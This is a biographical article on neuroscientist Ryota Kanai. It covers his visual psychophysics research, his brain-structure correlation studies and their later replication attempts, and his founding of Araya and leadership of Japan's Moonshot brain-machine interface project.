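# Ryota Kanai: from visual neuroscience to founding Araya in Tokyo

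## Kyoto, Utrecht and Caltech: experiments on what people see

Ryota Kanai is a Japanese neuroscientist and the founder and chief executive of Araya, a Tokyo company he started in 2013. He graduated from Kyoto University's Faculty of Science in 2000 and received his doctorate, cum laude, from Utrecht University in the Netherlands in 2005. He then worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) until 2007 and at University College London until 2012. He became Reader in Cognitive Neuroscience, a rank just below full professor, at the University of Sussex, and has worked full time at Araya since 2015. GESDA's *Ryota Kanai*, a profile from a Geneva science diplomacy foundation, lists the institutions in order, and researchmap's *Ryota Kanai*, an entry in a Japanese directory of researchers, gives the dates of the posts.

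His early work was in psychophysics, which measures how people's reports of what they see depend on the physical stimulus. An experimenter varies one physical quantity in small steps and asks a forced-choice question about it, such as which of two bars is further to the right. After some hundreds of trials, the experimenter fits a curve to the proportion of each answer. The two bars look aligned to the observer where the curve crosses one half. If they are physically out of line at that point, the offset between them is the size of the illusion.

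Consciousness researchers usually distinguish two senses of the word. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like, such as the redness of red. Access consciousness is information being available for report, reasoning and the control of action. An answer in a psychophysical experiment is a report, so strictly speaking it measures access, and it is informative about phenomenal experience only if people's reports track what they experience. Illusions give the experimenter some control, though they don't remove this difficulty. If the experience changes while the stimulus stays the same, an accompanying change in the brain cannot be due to a change in the stimulus. It may reflect the processes underlying awareness, but it may also reflect attention or preparation of the report, which is a standing worry in this field.

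At Kyoto, in 1999 and 2000, Kanai shared an office with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, with whom he worked again years later on a larger consciousness project. Tsuchiya (2006), in his doctoral thesis, *Attention and Awareness*, called Kanai "my best friend, colleague, and rival". Tsuchiya left for Caltech in April 2000 and, after a five-minute meeting, talked his way into the laboratory of the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He and Kanai later translated Koch's book *The Quest for Consciousness* into Japanese as a private project. Their interest in consciousness was slightly daring for young scientists. Clifford (2004), in *Inner-eye exploration*, a review of the book, recalled that until recently researchers who admitted to working on consciousness risked being dismissed as cranks.

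Kanai went to Utrecht in September 2001 and joined the psychonomics division of the Helmholtz Institute. His supervisor was very probably Frans Verstraten, because the page *Hendrik Antoon* on Neurotree, an online academic family tree, lists Kanai under him, and the two men published together repeatedly. In *Time dilation in dynamic visual display*, for instance, they worked with Paffen and other colleagues on the old observation that a changing display seems to last longer than a static one. The most thorough of the Utrecht papers came out of a collaboration with Caltech.

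### The flash-lag study

In the flash-lag effect, a moving object appears ahead of a flash that is aligned with it. Wolfgang Metzger discovered the effect, but it attracted little attention until Romi Nijhawan revived it in the 1990s, according to *The Flash-Lag Effect as a Motion-Based Predictive Shift* (2017). Nijhawan explained it as motion extrapolation. Signals take time to get from the eye through the brain, so a moving object has already moved on when the brain registers it, and the brain compensates by shifting the object's perceived position forward. A flash comes without warning, so the brain doesn't make this correction for it.

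Other researchers proposed explanations that don't involve prediction. The visual system may process moving objects faster than flashes, so that the object has moved on by the time the flash registers (differential latency). It may average an object's positions over time (temporal integration), or use what happens after the flash to determine where the object was (postdiction). Or the observer may need a moment to shift attention from the flash to the object.

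Stopping the moving object at the instant of the flash tests all of these explanations. Nearly every rival to extrapolation implies that the lag should then disappear, because there is no later motion to register, average in or reason back from. Simple extrapolation implies that the object should appear to overshoot its stopping point. Most laboratories had found no lag in this condition, which seemed to count against extrapolation, but a few had found one, for example by using blurred edges. In *Stopping the motion and sleuthing the flash-lag effect* (2004), Kanai, Bhavin Sheth and Shinsuke Shimojo investigated what determined whether the lag occurred. Sheth and Shimojo were both at Caltech, and Sheth and Kanai contributed equally.

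In their basic set-up, a bar slid toward the point where the observer was looking, at 16 degrees of visual angle per second, and vanished. On its last frame, a second bar flashed for 13 milliseconds, far above or below it. Four observers judged which bar had been further to the right. They placed the moving bar 0.4 degrees too far along, which is about four millimetres on the screen at their viewing distance, or the distance the bar covered in 25 milliseconds. An earlier study had measured a lag of 45 milliseconds for uninterrupted motion, so the effect was smaller than usual, but under most of the theories there should have been no lag at all. The lag disappeared when Kanai and colleagues brought the bars close together and near the centre of gaze, as earlier laboratories had mostly done.

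People who must choose one bar or the other might name the moving one out of habit, even when they see the two in line. So ten observers got a third option, "aligned", to rule this out. They still put the moving bar ahead on 65% of trials and the flash ahead on 13%.

To separate the things that differed between the two set-ups, Kanai and colleagues then varied each on its own, over 4,860 trials per observer, and fitted a weighted sum:

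lag = 4.48 × (moving bar's distance from centre of gaze) − 2.25 × (flash's distance from centre of gaze) + 2.62 × (separation of the bars)

The distances here are numbered in steps of about three degrees. The minus sign means that, surprisingly, a flash nearer the centre of gaze, where vision is best, made the error worse. They attributed this to crowding, in which an object near the centre makes it harder to place another one further out on the same side. To check this, they moved the flash to the opposite side of the fixation point, at the same distance from it. The bars were now further apart, which by itself should have increased the lag, but the lag fell from 13.91 to 9.39 arcminutes.

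Other manipulations supported the same conclusion. The lag was larger when the moving bar was in the upper half of the visual field, where vision is less reliable, than when it was in the lower half (13.89 arcminutes against 9.21). Which half held the flash hardly mattered. The lag was largest when the bars were so faint that observers could barely see them against the background. It disappeared if the moving bar stayed on the screen after stopping, but leaving the reference bar on made no difference. The lag was smaller when the bar moved away from the centre of gaze, but it still occurred, which rules out the idea that people merely remember moving things as more central than they were.

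If the lag came from a fixed delay, it would grow in proportion to speed, as it does when motion continues past the flash. But on the curve Kanai and colleagues fitted, an eightfold increase in speed raised the lag by only about a third.

They concluded that the error depends on uncertainty about where the moving bar ended up. They called this uncertainty necessary but not sufficient, because an observer who is merely unsure should err backward as often as forward. To explain the forward bias, they proposed the asymmetric spread account. A moving object excites the brain cells just ahead of it, through sideways connections, and leaves inhibited cells behind it. If the signal for the final position is strong, its peak dominates and people see the bar where it stopped. If the signal is weak, the small hump of activity ahead and the suppression behind pull the estimate forward.

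The neural part of this account is a sketch based on other people's recordings. Kanai and colleagues neither simulated nor measured the activity. The behavioural part is considerably stronger, but they pointed to a direct sign of uncertainty only in the contrast experiment, where observers' answers changed less sharply as the flash moved. In the other experiments, they inferred uncertainty from what was already well known about peripheral or crowded vision. The groups were also small, between three and ten people, with Kanai himself among the observers, as was usual in psychophysics.

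Later researchers did not settle on this or any other explanation. *Motion Extrapolation in the Central Fovea* (2012) still treated it as a general rule that no lag occurs when the object disappears with the flash, and defended extrapolation by proposing that the abrupt stop produces a strong signal that cancels the forward shift. The 2004 results would fit that idea too, since a faint or peripheral bar presumably gives a weaker stop signal. In *Do the flash-lag effect and representational momentum involve similar extrapolations?* (2013), Hubbard suggested that at least some cases of flash-lag belong to a broader tendency to represent a moving target as further along than it was, which Kanai and colleagues had mentioned as related to their own finding.

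The dispute between prediction and timing has continued since. Brain recordings in *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position* (2023) showed that parts of the visual system encode a moving object's position before signals from the eye could have indicated it. No theory based on processing speed alone explains this. The finding fits the asymmetric spread account, in which activity also runs ahead of the object, but does not test that account's claim about uncertainty. *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, published the same year, argued instead that experiments in which the object unexpectedly changes speed or direction rule out extrapolation, and that the lag arises because the brain samples the two positions at different moments. *Cortical Origins of the Flash-Lag Effect Distortions*, from September 2026, describes the mechanisms as still largely debated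 and proposes another, waves of activity travelling across the visual cortex.

### Making things disappear

Observers in the flash-lag experiments saw the bar in the wrong place. In other experiments, Kanai made people stop seeing an object altogether. A faint object in the corner of the eye has been known since 1804 to fade when people stare steadily at something else, but the fading takes a long and unpredictable amount of time. In 2003, Kanai and Kamitani reported a way to produce it on cue in *Time-Locked Perceptual Fading Induced by Visual Transients*.

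Four observers, again including Kanai, fixed their eyes on a point while a red disk was shown well off to one side, on a green background of nearly the same brightness. After a second and a half, a white disk flashed nearby for 40 milliseconds. The red disk seemed to vanish with the flash and stayed invisible for two or three seconds, though it was still on the screen. Without a flash, observers lost sight of it in an average of 9% of three-second trials. With the flash in the most effective position, three of the four lost sight of it in every trial and the fourth in 93% of trials.

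The disk faded less often the further away the flash was. If the flash had merely drawn attention away, a distant flash should have worked at least as well as a near one. Kanai and Kamitani could also make four disks in a row vanish one after another by moving a flash along between them. Even without a separate flash, switching the red disk itself off for 80 milliseconds and on again could make it vanish, though less reliably. They suggested that the strong, sudden signal competes with the weak, steady one for the same cells and suppresses it, but left open at what stage of vision this happens. The method is useful for studying awareness because experimenters know exactly when an object will vanish and can look for what changes in the brain at that moment.

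Yukiyasu Kamitani was then at Harvard Medical School, but he had earned his doctorate at Caltech in 2001 and published with Shimojo, according to his publication list at ATR, a Japanese research institute. Kanai also had ties to Caltech before he worked there. The journal received the flash-lag paper in June 2003, more than two years before he finished at Utrecht. He held his Caltech post from October 2005 to September 2007, according to researchmap, and a paper from the end of that period gives his address as Caltech's Division of Biology.

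There he extended the work on vanishing disks with Farshad Moradi, a doctoral student of Shimojo and Koch. Moradi (2007), in *Conscious Awareness Determined by Selective Gating of Information in Early Visual Areas*, credits Kanai with an equal share in the chapter on this work. They found that a sudden visual change, after a period of adaptation, also flips perception of ambiguous displays. These included the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to turn inside out as one looks at it, and binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and people see the two in turn. The vanishing and the flips, which had seemed unrelated, may share a mechanism, since the same kind of trigger works on both.

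Attention repeatedly complicated these experiments. *De-confounding the neural constitution of phenomenal consciousness from attention, report and memory* cites a 2006 study by Kanai, Tsuchiya and Verstraten of how far deliberate attention reaches into unconscious vision. *Dynamic Perceptual Changes in Audiovisual Simultaneity* (Kanai, Sheth and colleagues, 2007), the paper with the Caltech address, dealt with attention and timing. A disk jumped around a ring of eight positions about twice a second, and a click sounded at the same point on every lap. Observers indicated which position coincided with the click. Their answer changed every five to ten seconds, usually drifting forward along the disk's path, although the display had not changed. The drift stopped when observers had to count letters in the middle of the trial. When something drew their attention to one disk, the click seemed to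 move toward it, whether that disk came slightly before or after the click.

If attention only sped up processing of what a person attends to, it could shift the match in one direction but not both. Kanai and colleagues concluded that people perceive a sound and a sight as simultaneous partly because the brain has already bound them into one event. They also considered whether unsure observers were just naming the disk they were attending to. They thought not, because attention shifted the match only to disks that appeared within about a tenth of a second of the click.

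## University College London and Sussex: linking brain structure to differences between people

Kanai's vision experiments had used a handful of observers to study how people in general see, but in London he began to study how people differ. In an early result from 2010, he, Bahador Bahrami and Geraint Rees reported a correlation between the structure of a person's parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, and how long that person sees an ambiguous display one way before their perception switches. Rees, a neurologist at University College London (UCL), became his main collaborator in this work.

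Kanai moved from UCL to Sussex in October 2012 and stayed until March 2015, according to researchmap. He led a laboratory at Sussex's Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science. From 2011 to 2014 he held a grant from PRESTO, a programme for individual researchers run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder. GESDA lists the Young Scientist Award of Japan's science ministry among his honours. He probably received it in April 2015, because researchmap lists an award in that month and the ministry usually gives its prizes then. Neither source connects the award to a particular piece of work.

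### Voxel-based morphometry

Most of the London studies used voxel-based morphometry, which compares the estimated amount of grey matter, point by point, across people's brain scans. Grey matter is the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. White matter consists mainly of the fibres that connect them. The method goes like this:

1. An MRI scanner takes a three-dimensional picture of each person's head, made up of small cubes called voxels. In Kanai's studies they were one millimetre across.
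2. Software estimates from the brightness and position of each voxel how much of it is grey matter.
3. The software stretches and squeezes each brain to fit a common template, so that a given coordinate means roughly the same place in everyone. This would erase the differences in size that the researchers are looking for, so the software rescales the values to compensate. If it has to double the volume of a structure to make it fit, it halves the grey-matter values there.
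4. It then blurs the maps, replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. Blurring evens out noise and leftover misalignment but loses detail. Kanai used a blur 12 millimetres wide, which is large next to a small structure such as the amygdala, deep in each side of the brain.
5. At every voxel, the researchers fit a regression across all the people in the sample:

   grey matter = a + b × trait + c × age + d × sex + e × total grey matter + error

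The researchers are interested in b. They include the other terms so that, for example, a difference between men and women isn't mistaken for a difference in the trait. They then correct for the number of tests. If they ran 100,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 5,000 would come out positive by chance. Family-wise error correction sets a much stricter threshold, which keeps the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain below 5%.

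Researchers who have a region in mind can average the grey matter over it and run a single test. This makes a weak effect much easier to detect, but it is legitimate only if they chose the region beforehand.

A correlation that passes these steps means that, in this sample, people with more of the trait tended to have more (or less) estimated grey matter at that spot. It doesn't show whether the brain difference leads to the trait or the other way round. Either is plausible, since long training can change brain structure. Something else, such as upbringing, might also affect both the trait and the brain structure. The method estimates grey matter from the brightness of an image rather than by counting cells, and brightness also depends on things like the fatty coating of nerve fibres and how still a person lay in the scanner.

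The size of the correlation matters as much as its existence. Its square is the share of the variation between people that the two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.3, which is large for this field, therefore accounts for 9% of the variation.

### Political orientation

The actor Colin Firth commissioned the best known of these studies when he was guest editor of BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2010. He and Tom Feilden, the programme's science correspondent, became co-authors. *Political Orientations Are Correlated with Brain Structure in Young Adults* (Kanai, Feilden and colleagues, 2011) analysed brain scans of 90 people from UCL's pool of volunteers, with an average age of 23.5. Each person placed themselves on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Nobody chose "very conservative", so in practice the scale had four points.

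They picked two regions in advance. One was the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which helps detect conflicts between competing responses. Earlier recordings had shown stronger conflict-related activity there in liberals. The other was the amygdala, which is involved in processing fear and other emotions. They chose it because conservatives in earlier studies had reacted more strongly to threatening faces.

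More liberal people had more grey matter in the anterior cingulate, with a correlation of about 0.27. More conservative people had more in the right amygdala, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation in the left amygdala was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. When Kanai and colleagues searched the whole brain, no region passed the corrected threshold. Using a more lenient threshold, they found two further candidates, the left insula (0.42) and the right entorhinal cortex (0.37).

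The evidence for the amygdala was weaker than it appeared. The p-values for the anterior cingulate (0.010) and the right amygdala (0.029) were not corrected for testing three regions, the third being the left amygdala. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by three. The anterior cingulate result would then have been 0.03, still below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the right amygdala result would have been 0.087, above it.

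Kanai and colleagues checked their results in 28 new volunteers, and all four correlations were significant again. They were also all larger than in the first sample: 0.49 for the anterior cingulate, 0.38 for the right amygdala, 0.55 for the insula and 0.61 for the entorhinal cortex. But in a sample of 28, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant. If the true correlation for the amygdala had been 0.23, as in the first sample, a sample that small would have produced a significant result only about one time in five. Success on all four therefore owed a good deal to luck, and the second sample provided little information about how large the true correlations were.

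They also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the volumes of the two main regions. It correctly distinguished people who called themselves conservative from those who called themselves very liberal 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test covered only these two ends of the scale and left out people who answered "liberal" or "middle-of-the-road".

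Kanai and colleagues suggested that people with a larger amygdala may be more sensitive to fear and so more drawn to conservative views, and that people with a larger anterior cingulate may tolerate uncertainty better. But they labelled this speculation, and pointed out that every brain region takes part in many mental processes, so a process cannot be inferred from a location alone. They wrote that their data could not establish cause, and that doing so would require a study following people over time. They had recruited from a narrow group to keep differences in background small. About 21% of UCL's students came from working-class families, against 35% nationally. Kanai and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for older or more varied voters.

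### Friends on Facebook

A companion study, *Online social network size is reflected in human brain structure* (Kanai, Bahrami and colleagues, 2011), used a larger sample and a stricter test. It compared the brain scans of 125 people with their number of Facebook friends. Three regions correlated with friend count at about 0.35 each after correction for the whole brain: the left middle temporal gyrus and the right superior temporal sulcus, both on the side of the brain, and the right entorhinal cortex, which helps people remember which name goes with which face. The amygdala, which another laboratory had already linked to the size of people's offline social networks, showed a significant correlation only when tested separately, at about 0.3 on each side. All five correlations were significant again in 40 new people.

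They then tested whether the same regions were linked to having many friends offline. In 65 people who had also filled in a questionnaire about parties, text messages and favours, only the right amygdala correlated with the size of the offline network, with a correlation of 0.26. The three regions that had passed the whole-brain test correlated with the number of Facebook friends even after allowing for offline friends. Kanai and colleagues took this to mean that keeping up a large online network draws on somewhat different abilities from keeping up an offline one. As in the political study, they could not tell whether making friends changes the brain or a certain kind of brain makes it easier to have friends.

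### Replications

By 2012 Kanai and various co-authors had also reported that brain structure correlated with distractibility, empathy, moral values and susceptibility to social influence. Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues in Amsterdam tested results of this kind in *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations* (2015). They looked for 17 correlations from five studies, two of them Kanai's, in 36 psychology students they had already scanned. They published their analysis plan online before looking at the data, so they could not adjust the method to produce a result. The original researchers agreed to the plan, and Kanai supplied maps of the regions he had found.

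Boekel and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor. In the form used here, it is the number of times likelier the data are if there is no correlation than if there is one in the predicted direction. A value of 1 is neutral, values between 1 and 3 are weak evidence against a correlation, and values below 1 favour one. Eight of the 17 correlations came from Kanai's studies:

| Trait and brain region | Original correlation (people) | Correlation in Boekel and colleagues | Bayes factor against a correlation |
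|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends, left middle temporal gyrus | 0.35 (125) | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| Facebook friends, right superior temporal sulcus | 0.35 (125) | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Facebook friends, right entorhinal cortex | 0.35 (125) | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| Facebook friends, left amygdala | 0.30 (125) | −0.14 | 7.8 |
| Facebook friends, right amygdala | 0.32 (125) | 0.02 | 4.4 |
| Offline network, right amygdala | 0.26 (65) | 0.30 | 0.6 |
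| Distractibility, left superior parietal lobe | 0.38 (144) | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| Distractibility, left prefrontal cortex | −0.28 (144) | −0.19 | 1.5 |

Only the link between the right amygdala and offline friends was as strong as in the original study. It was the only one of the 17 for which the Bayes factor favoured a correlation, and the evidence was weak. The two distractibility results were close to neutral. Boekel and colleagues also ran an unplanned second analysis to test whether the data fitted the original effect size better than no effect. For distractibility, the data fitted Kanai's original effect size slightly better. The Facebook results did worst, with moderate evidence against three of the five.

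Boekel and colleagues excluded the political study from their test. They had given their students the same question about politics, but nobody placed themselves to the right of "middle-of-the-road", and they judged that the answers varied too little to be useful. They still reported the results in the supplement to *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations*. The correlation for the anterior cingulate was in the same direction as Kanai's but weaker (0.16), and the one for the right amygdala was slightly in the opposite direction. They also had to leave out two of Kanai's studies of ambiguous displays because of problems with the maps of the regions.

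Kanai replied in *Cortex*, which had published the replication, and the Amsterdam group answered him there in *Challenges in replicating brain-behavior correlations* (2016). He had also written to a *Discover* magazine blogger about the replication's limitations. According to Discover's *Failed Replications*, his first point was that one finding had clearly replicated. He presumably meant the one about the amygdala and offline friends, which also passed a conventional significance test.

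He was right about that finding, and the small sample is a good reason not to treat the others as refuted. With 35 people, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true one as high as about 0.39, so the entorhinal result doesn't rule out Kanai's original figure, although the result for Facebook friends and the left amygdala does rule out the original figure for that correlation. Boekel and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was smaller than most of the original ones, but argued that it was still informative where the Bayes factor was clearly above 3, as it was for eight of the 17 correlations. They also conceded that averaging over a fixed region can hide a real effect if its location varies between samples. In a 2017 corrigendum, they corrected a processing error that affected only other laboratories' findings and changed none of the conclusions.

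Later work with much larger samples suggests that the problem was general. *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations* describes searches for links between grey matter and psychological traits in two samples, one of which included patients. Regions linked to a trait in one part of the data were seldom linked to it in another. The direction of the correlations was more consistent, which suggests that some of the effects are real but too small for ordinary studies to detect reliably. *Empirical facts from search for replicable associations*, a follow-up using cortical thickness, reports similarly poor replication, which was worse in smaller samples.

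Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024) tested the political study's findings more thoroughly in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, using scans of 928 young Dutch adults, about ten times the size of Kanai's main sample. The participants matched the Dutch population in education and included supporters of parties from the radical left to the religious right. They rated themselves on a seven-point scale from progressive to conservative.

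Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues found the amygdala link again, but with a correlation of 0.068 instead of 0.23 (p = 0.041). The two measures shared less than half a percent of their variation, down from about 5%. The amygdala difference between a typical progressive and a typical conservative was 10 cubic millimetres, slightly more than the volume of a sesame seed. The study did not replicate the anterior cingulate link. The correlation with the self-rating was close to zero, and an association with people's views on social issues appeared in only one half of the sample.

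The surviving result is also rather fragile. It appeared for only one of four measures of ideology, the progressive-conservative self-rating. Opinions on social issues, opinions on economic issues and self-placement on the economic left or right showed no relationship with the amygdala. The self-rating was the closest match to Kanai's question, so it was the fair one to test, but a p-value of 0.041 on one measure out of four is not strong support. Other studies are divided. Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues review two small American samples that showed no significant link between self-reported ideology and the amygdala, while a study of Chinese Singaporeans did find one, according to the review *The Amygdala and Politics*.

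Small samples explain most of the shrinkage. In a sample of 90, only correlations above about 0.21 count as significant. If the true correlation is 0.068, any significant result from a sample that size would overstate it at least threefold, and most such studies would find no significant correlation. A study would need about 1,700 people to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.068. *From big associations to big practices* (2025) makes the same point about links between personality and the brain, most of which came from samples far too small to establish them.

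Researchers still do not know whether the amygdala influences political views. Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues cite a comparison of patients with brain damage and healthy people that linked conservatism to damage in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, but not to damage in the amygdala. By then, Kanai had also turned to the prefrontal cortex, which researchers can stimulate from outside the head, unlike the deeper amygdala. He and Chawke reported that stimulating it changed people's level of conservatism.

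## Founding and running Araya

Kanai founded Araya, at first called Araya Brain Imaging, in December 2013 while still at Sussex. It sold the kind of work he had been doing in London. Zonebourse's *Kohei Harada*, a profile of an Araya director on a financial data site, lists its services as MRI analysis, help with experiments and measurements, and neuromarketing, which uses recordings of the brain or body to study how people respond to products. The profile names Yoshinobu Kano as co-founder, but the World OMOSIROI Award's page on Kanai mentions only Kanai. By 2016, the year after he joined full time, he was both representative director and chief scientist, according to NII's *Kanai Ryota*, an entry in a Japanese database of researchers.

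The business soon moved away from brain scans. In 2018, Kanai told Tara Chklovski, who runs the education nonprofit Iridescent, that Araya worked for big companies and that most of their problems involved recognising images. One project was to count the tuna in a fish farm, a task Araya hadn't expected to need AI. Many customers wanted to use AI but didn't know what for, so finding a problem worth solving was part of Araya's job. Kanai called this the business side and said "our real interest is to understand human consciousness."

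Araya's first known investor, the Tokyo venture capital firm Global Brain, seems to have shared that interest. According to Parsers VC, a database of start-up investments, the firm invested in August 2016 and described Araya as a start-up working toward artificial consciousness. Global Brain (2017) announced that Araya would be the Japanese coordinator of the General AI Challenge, a contest run by the Czech company GoodAI with $5 million in prizes. Kanai said he hoped the contest would give Araya insights into the computational basis of consciousness.

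### Making neural networks smaller

Kanai also told Chklovski that each surveillance camera would have needed an expensive graphics processor to recognise what it was filming in real time. Companies, including Araya, were therefore competing to make neural networks light enough to run on cameras and phones.

Most of the computation in an image-recognition network is multiplication. Each layer produces a stack of maps of the picture, which might show where edges or certain textures are. To calculate one point on one new map, the network takes a small patch, often three points by three, from every map in the previous layer and multiplies each value by a learned weight. With 64 maps going in and 64 coming out, each point in the picture requires 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 multiplications. For a picture of 100 by 100 points, a single layer requires about 369 million multiplications.

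One way to reduce this is pruning. Engineers delete the maps that contribute least to the answer, then retrain the rest of the network to make up for the loss. If they delete half the maps in every layer, both 64s become 32 and the number of multiplications falls to 9,216, a quarter of what it was. If they keep only a quarter of the maps, it falls to a sixteenth. Another way is quantisation, or rounding the weights so that each takes up, say, 8 bits of memory instead of 32. Both methods throw information away, so engineers have to stop before the network makes more mistakes than the customer can accept. Parsers VC says Araya's technology compressed networks to between a quarter and a sixteenth of their original size.

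### Funding, size and awards

Two databases give different dates for Araya's Series B round. Parsers VC lists a Series B of $4.2 million in October 2019, while VCBacked's page *ARAYA* dates the Series B to March 2022. VCBacked lists Mitsubishi UFJ Capital, SMBC Venture Capital, Globis Capital Partners and Venture Labo Investment as investors alongside Global Brain.

In July 2025, Araya had 99 employees and a valuation of ¥5.2 billion (about $35 million), according to the company profile shown with an internship advertisement, Araya's *[R&D]Intern (HCI)の求人* (2025). The profile describes a business that still depends largely on industrial customers, with products such as visual inspection systems for factories and autonomous construction machines. By June 2026, the company had 102 employees and practically the same valuation.

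GESDA lists two industry awards for Kanai: the ET/IoT Technology Award in 2019 and the JEITA Venture Award, from Japan's electronics industry association, in 2020. He also won the seventh World OMOSIROI Award, named after the Japanese word for "interesting". The award's page mentions his research on consciousness and his work applying AI and brain science in industry.

### The Moonshot project

Since 2020, Kanai has also managed a government research project on brain-machine interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. It is part of Moonshot, a Japanese programme for ambitious long-term research, under a goal of freeing people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. The Cabinet Office describes the project's aim as developing "cybernetic avatars" that people control by intention. These avatars can be robots or on-screen characters, and software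 estimates the person's intention from brain activity. In early project slides titled *Liberation from Biological Limitations via Physical, Cognitive and Perceptual Augmentation*, Kanai also hoped to help people learn skills faster, ease trauma by changing the past in virtual reality, and send information directly from one brain to another.

The project's official host is ATR, the research institute where Kamitani worked. ATR handles the contracts and the reporting to JST, and Kanai took a post there because it had long experience of running national projects. *身体的能力と知覚能力の拡張による身体の制約からの解放*, Kanai's progress report for the year to March 2025, describes 24 research tasks. The partners include Keio University, Osaka University, the University of Tokyo, Sony Computer Science Laboratories, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the University of Melbourne.

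Four of the tasks are at Araya, and Kanai leads one of them. He therefore manages a project that pays his own company, though JST has some control over this. According to its rules for the 2025 review, *令和 7 年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標 1）*, JST reviews projects in their third year, and again in the fifth and eighth if they run for more than five years, and it can revise or stop the research.

The main technical trade-off is between signal quality and risk to the user. Electrodes on or in the brain pick up a clear signal but require surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records from the scalp, is safe and fairly cheap, but the skull blurs the signal. The project is working on both kinds of electrode, on electrodes inside blood vessels as a compromise, and on methods that don't touch the body, such as judging someone's mood from video.

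The most striking surgical result comes from Takufumi Yanagisawa's group at Osaka, which recorded from electrodes inside people's skulls while they imagined pictures. The group used CLIP, an AI model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Their decoder estimated the imagined picture's list from the brain activity, and the software then searched two million pictures for the one with the closest list. It showed a result within 250 milliseconds. The system matches pictures by meaning, so someone who imagines a dog may well get a different dog. The group aimed to give people at least 80% control over the output, and Kanai considers that target met. They released the work as a preprint in 2024.

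At UCSF, Edward Chang's group worked with a participant who has 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Software turns the participant's attempted speech into text and makes an avatar perform the gestures the participant attempts, and it can do both at once.

Other surgical work is at an earlier stage. Nishimura's group in Tokyo gave a chip to a monkey with a damaged spinal cord. The chip detects activity in the brain's motor area and stimulates the spinal cord in response. The monkey's paralysed thumb and index finger bent, but its grip on a lever did not improve.

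Researchers have so far tested the electrodes in blood vessels only in animals. Surgeons thread a thin wire through the veins to the brain, so they don't have to open the skull. At Osaka they tried to leave such devices in seven miniature pigs, succeeded in four, and recorded for up to 49 days. When the researchers stimulated a pig's left or right forelimb, a decoder using signals from the large vein along the top of the brain identified the correct side 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With signals from a smaller vein on the brain's surface, it was right 65.5% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from accurate enough to control a robot.

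Junichi Ushiba's group at Keio has made EEG, a non-surgical method, quicker to set up. Brain rhythms differ in frequency from person to person, so a device normally has to be calibrated for each user. Iwama and Ushiba published a method in 2024 that updates an estimate of the user's rhythm as the data come in. A related patent application gives a calibration time of at most 30 seconds and an error of no more than one cycle per second. The group is building the method into EEG headphones, and the company Lifescapes has an exclusive licence to use it.

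As part of his own task, Kanai tested how much EEG adds to an ordinary camera. His team used existing recordings of people playing table tennis to try to predict, a tenth of a second before each stroke, whether the player would hit to the left or the right. When the EEG model predicted a given side, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used only the player's posture on video did better, at 64%, and combining the two reached 67%. Kanai concluded that EEG can improve on video alone, though the gain was only three percentage points.

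In *Building Trust in Neurotechnology* (2024), Kanai argued that people will accept brain-machine interfaces only if they trust them, since the technology raises worries about mental privacy. The project has therefore published guidebooks for companies that sell brain devices to consumers. The second contains a table of things to check, such as safety, scientific evidence and what customers are told. Its creators avoided the word "checklist" because they feared that companies would advertise a completed one as government approval. The OECD included the guidebook in its Neurotechnology Toolkit, and UNESCO appointed Kanai to the expert group that drafted its recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

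### Decoding speech at Araya

Araya's best documented contribution to the project is its work on speech, which Shuntaro Sasai leads. He joined the company in 2020 as a director and chief research officer after working at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to his page on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts.

Implants can already restore some communication to people who have lost their speech, but they require brain surgery. Sasai's team wants to do the same with EEG and make up for the poor signal with a very large amount of data. Earlier researchers mostly used short recordings and software that chose between a few dozen options. Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues (2024), who included Kanai and Sasai, recorded one person for 175 hours. They trained a network to produce similar representations for a stretch of EEG and the speech that went with it. To decode new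 EEG, the network compares it with a set of candidate speech segments and picks the closest. This works for segments that were not in the training data, but the system does not write out whatever a person says.

A patient can't easily sit through 175 hours of recording. Laboratories also use different equipment, which makes their data hard to pool. Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A Silent Speech Decoding System from EEG and EMG with Heterogenous Electrode Configurations*, built networks that accept different arrangements of electrodes. EMG, or electromyography, records the electrical activity of muscles, here those used in speaking. In its Moonshot work, Araya gives each person their own small conversion layer, which feeds into a shared network. The shared network learns mostly from healthy people, and only the small layer has to fit the patient. Kanai reports that this was much more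 accurate than training on one person alone.

In June 2026 the team described a much larger dataset, JapanEEG, in *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,020 hours of EEG, facial muscle activity and sound recorded from three healthy men, who read aloud from books or spoke the dialogue of a text-based video game for as long as they felt able to. The next largest public EEG dataset of speech production in the team's comparison has a little over 45 hours. Kanai is not an author, but the team thanks him for his guidance as manager of the grant programme.

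The dataset has many hours of recordings but few participants, and about 80% of the recording time comes from one 32-year-old man. Only he did the task closest to what a paralysed patient would need, listening to five seconds of his own speech and then repeating it in his head. This produced 28.5 hours of imagined speech. He pressed a key to start each repetition, so some of the brain activity at the start may come from the key press.

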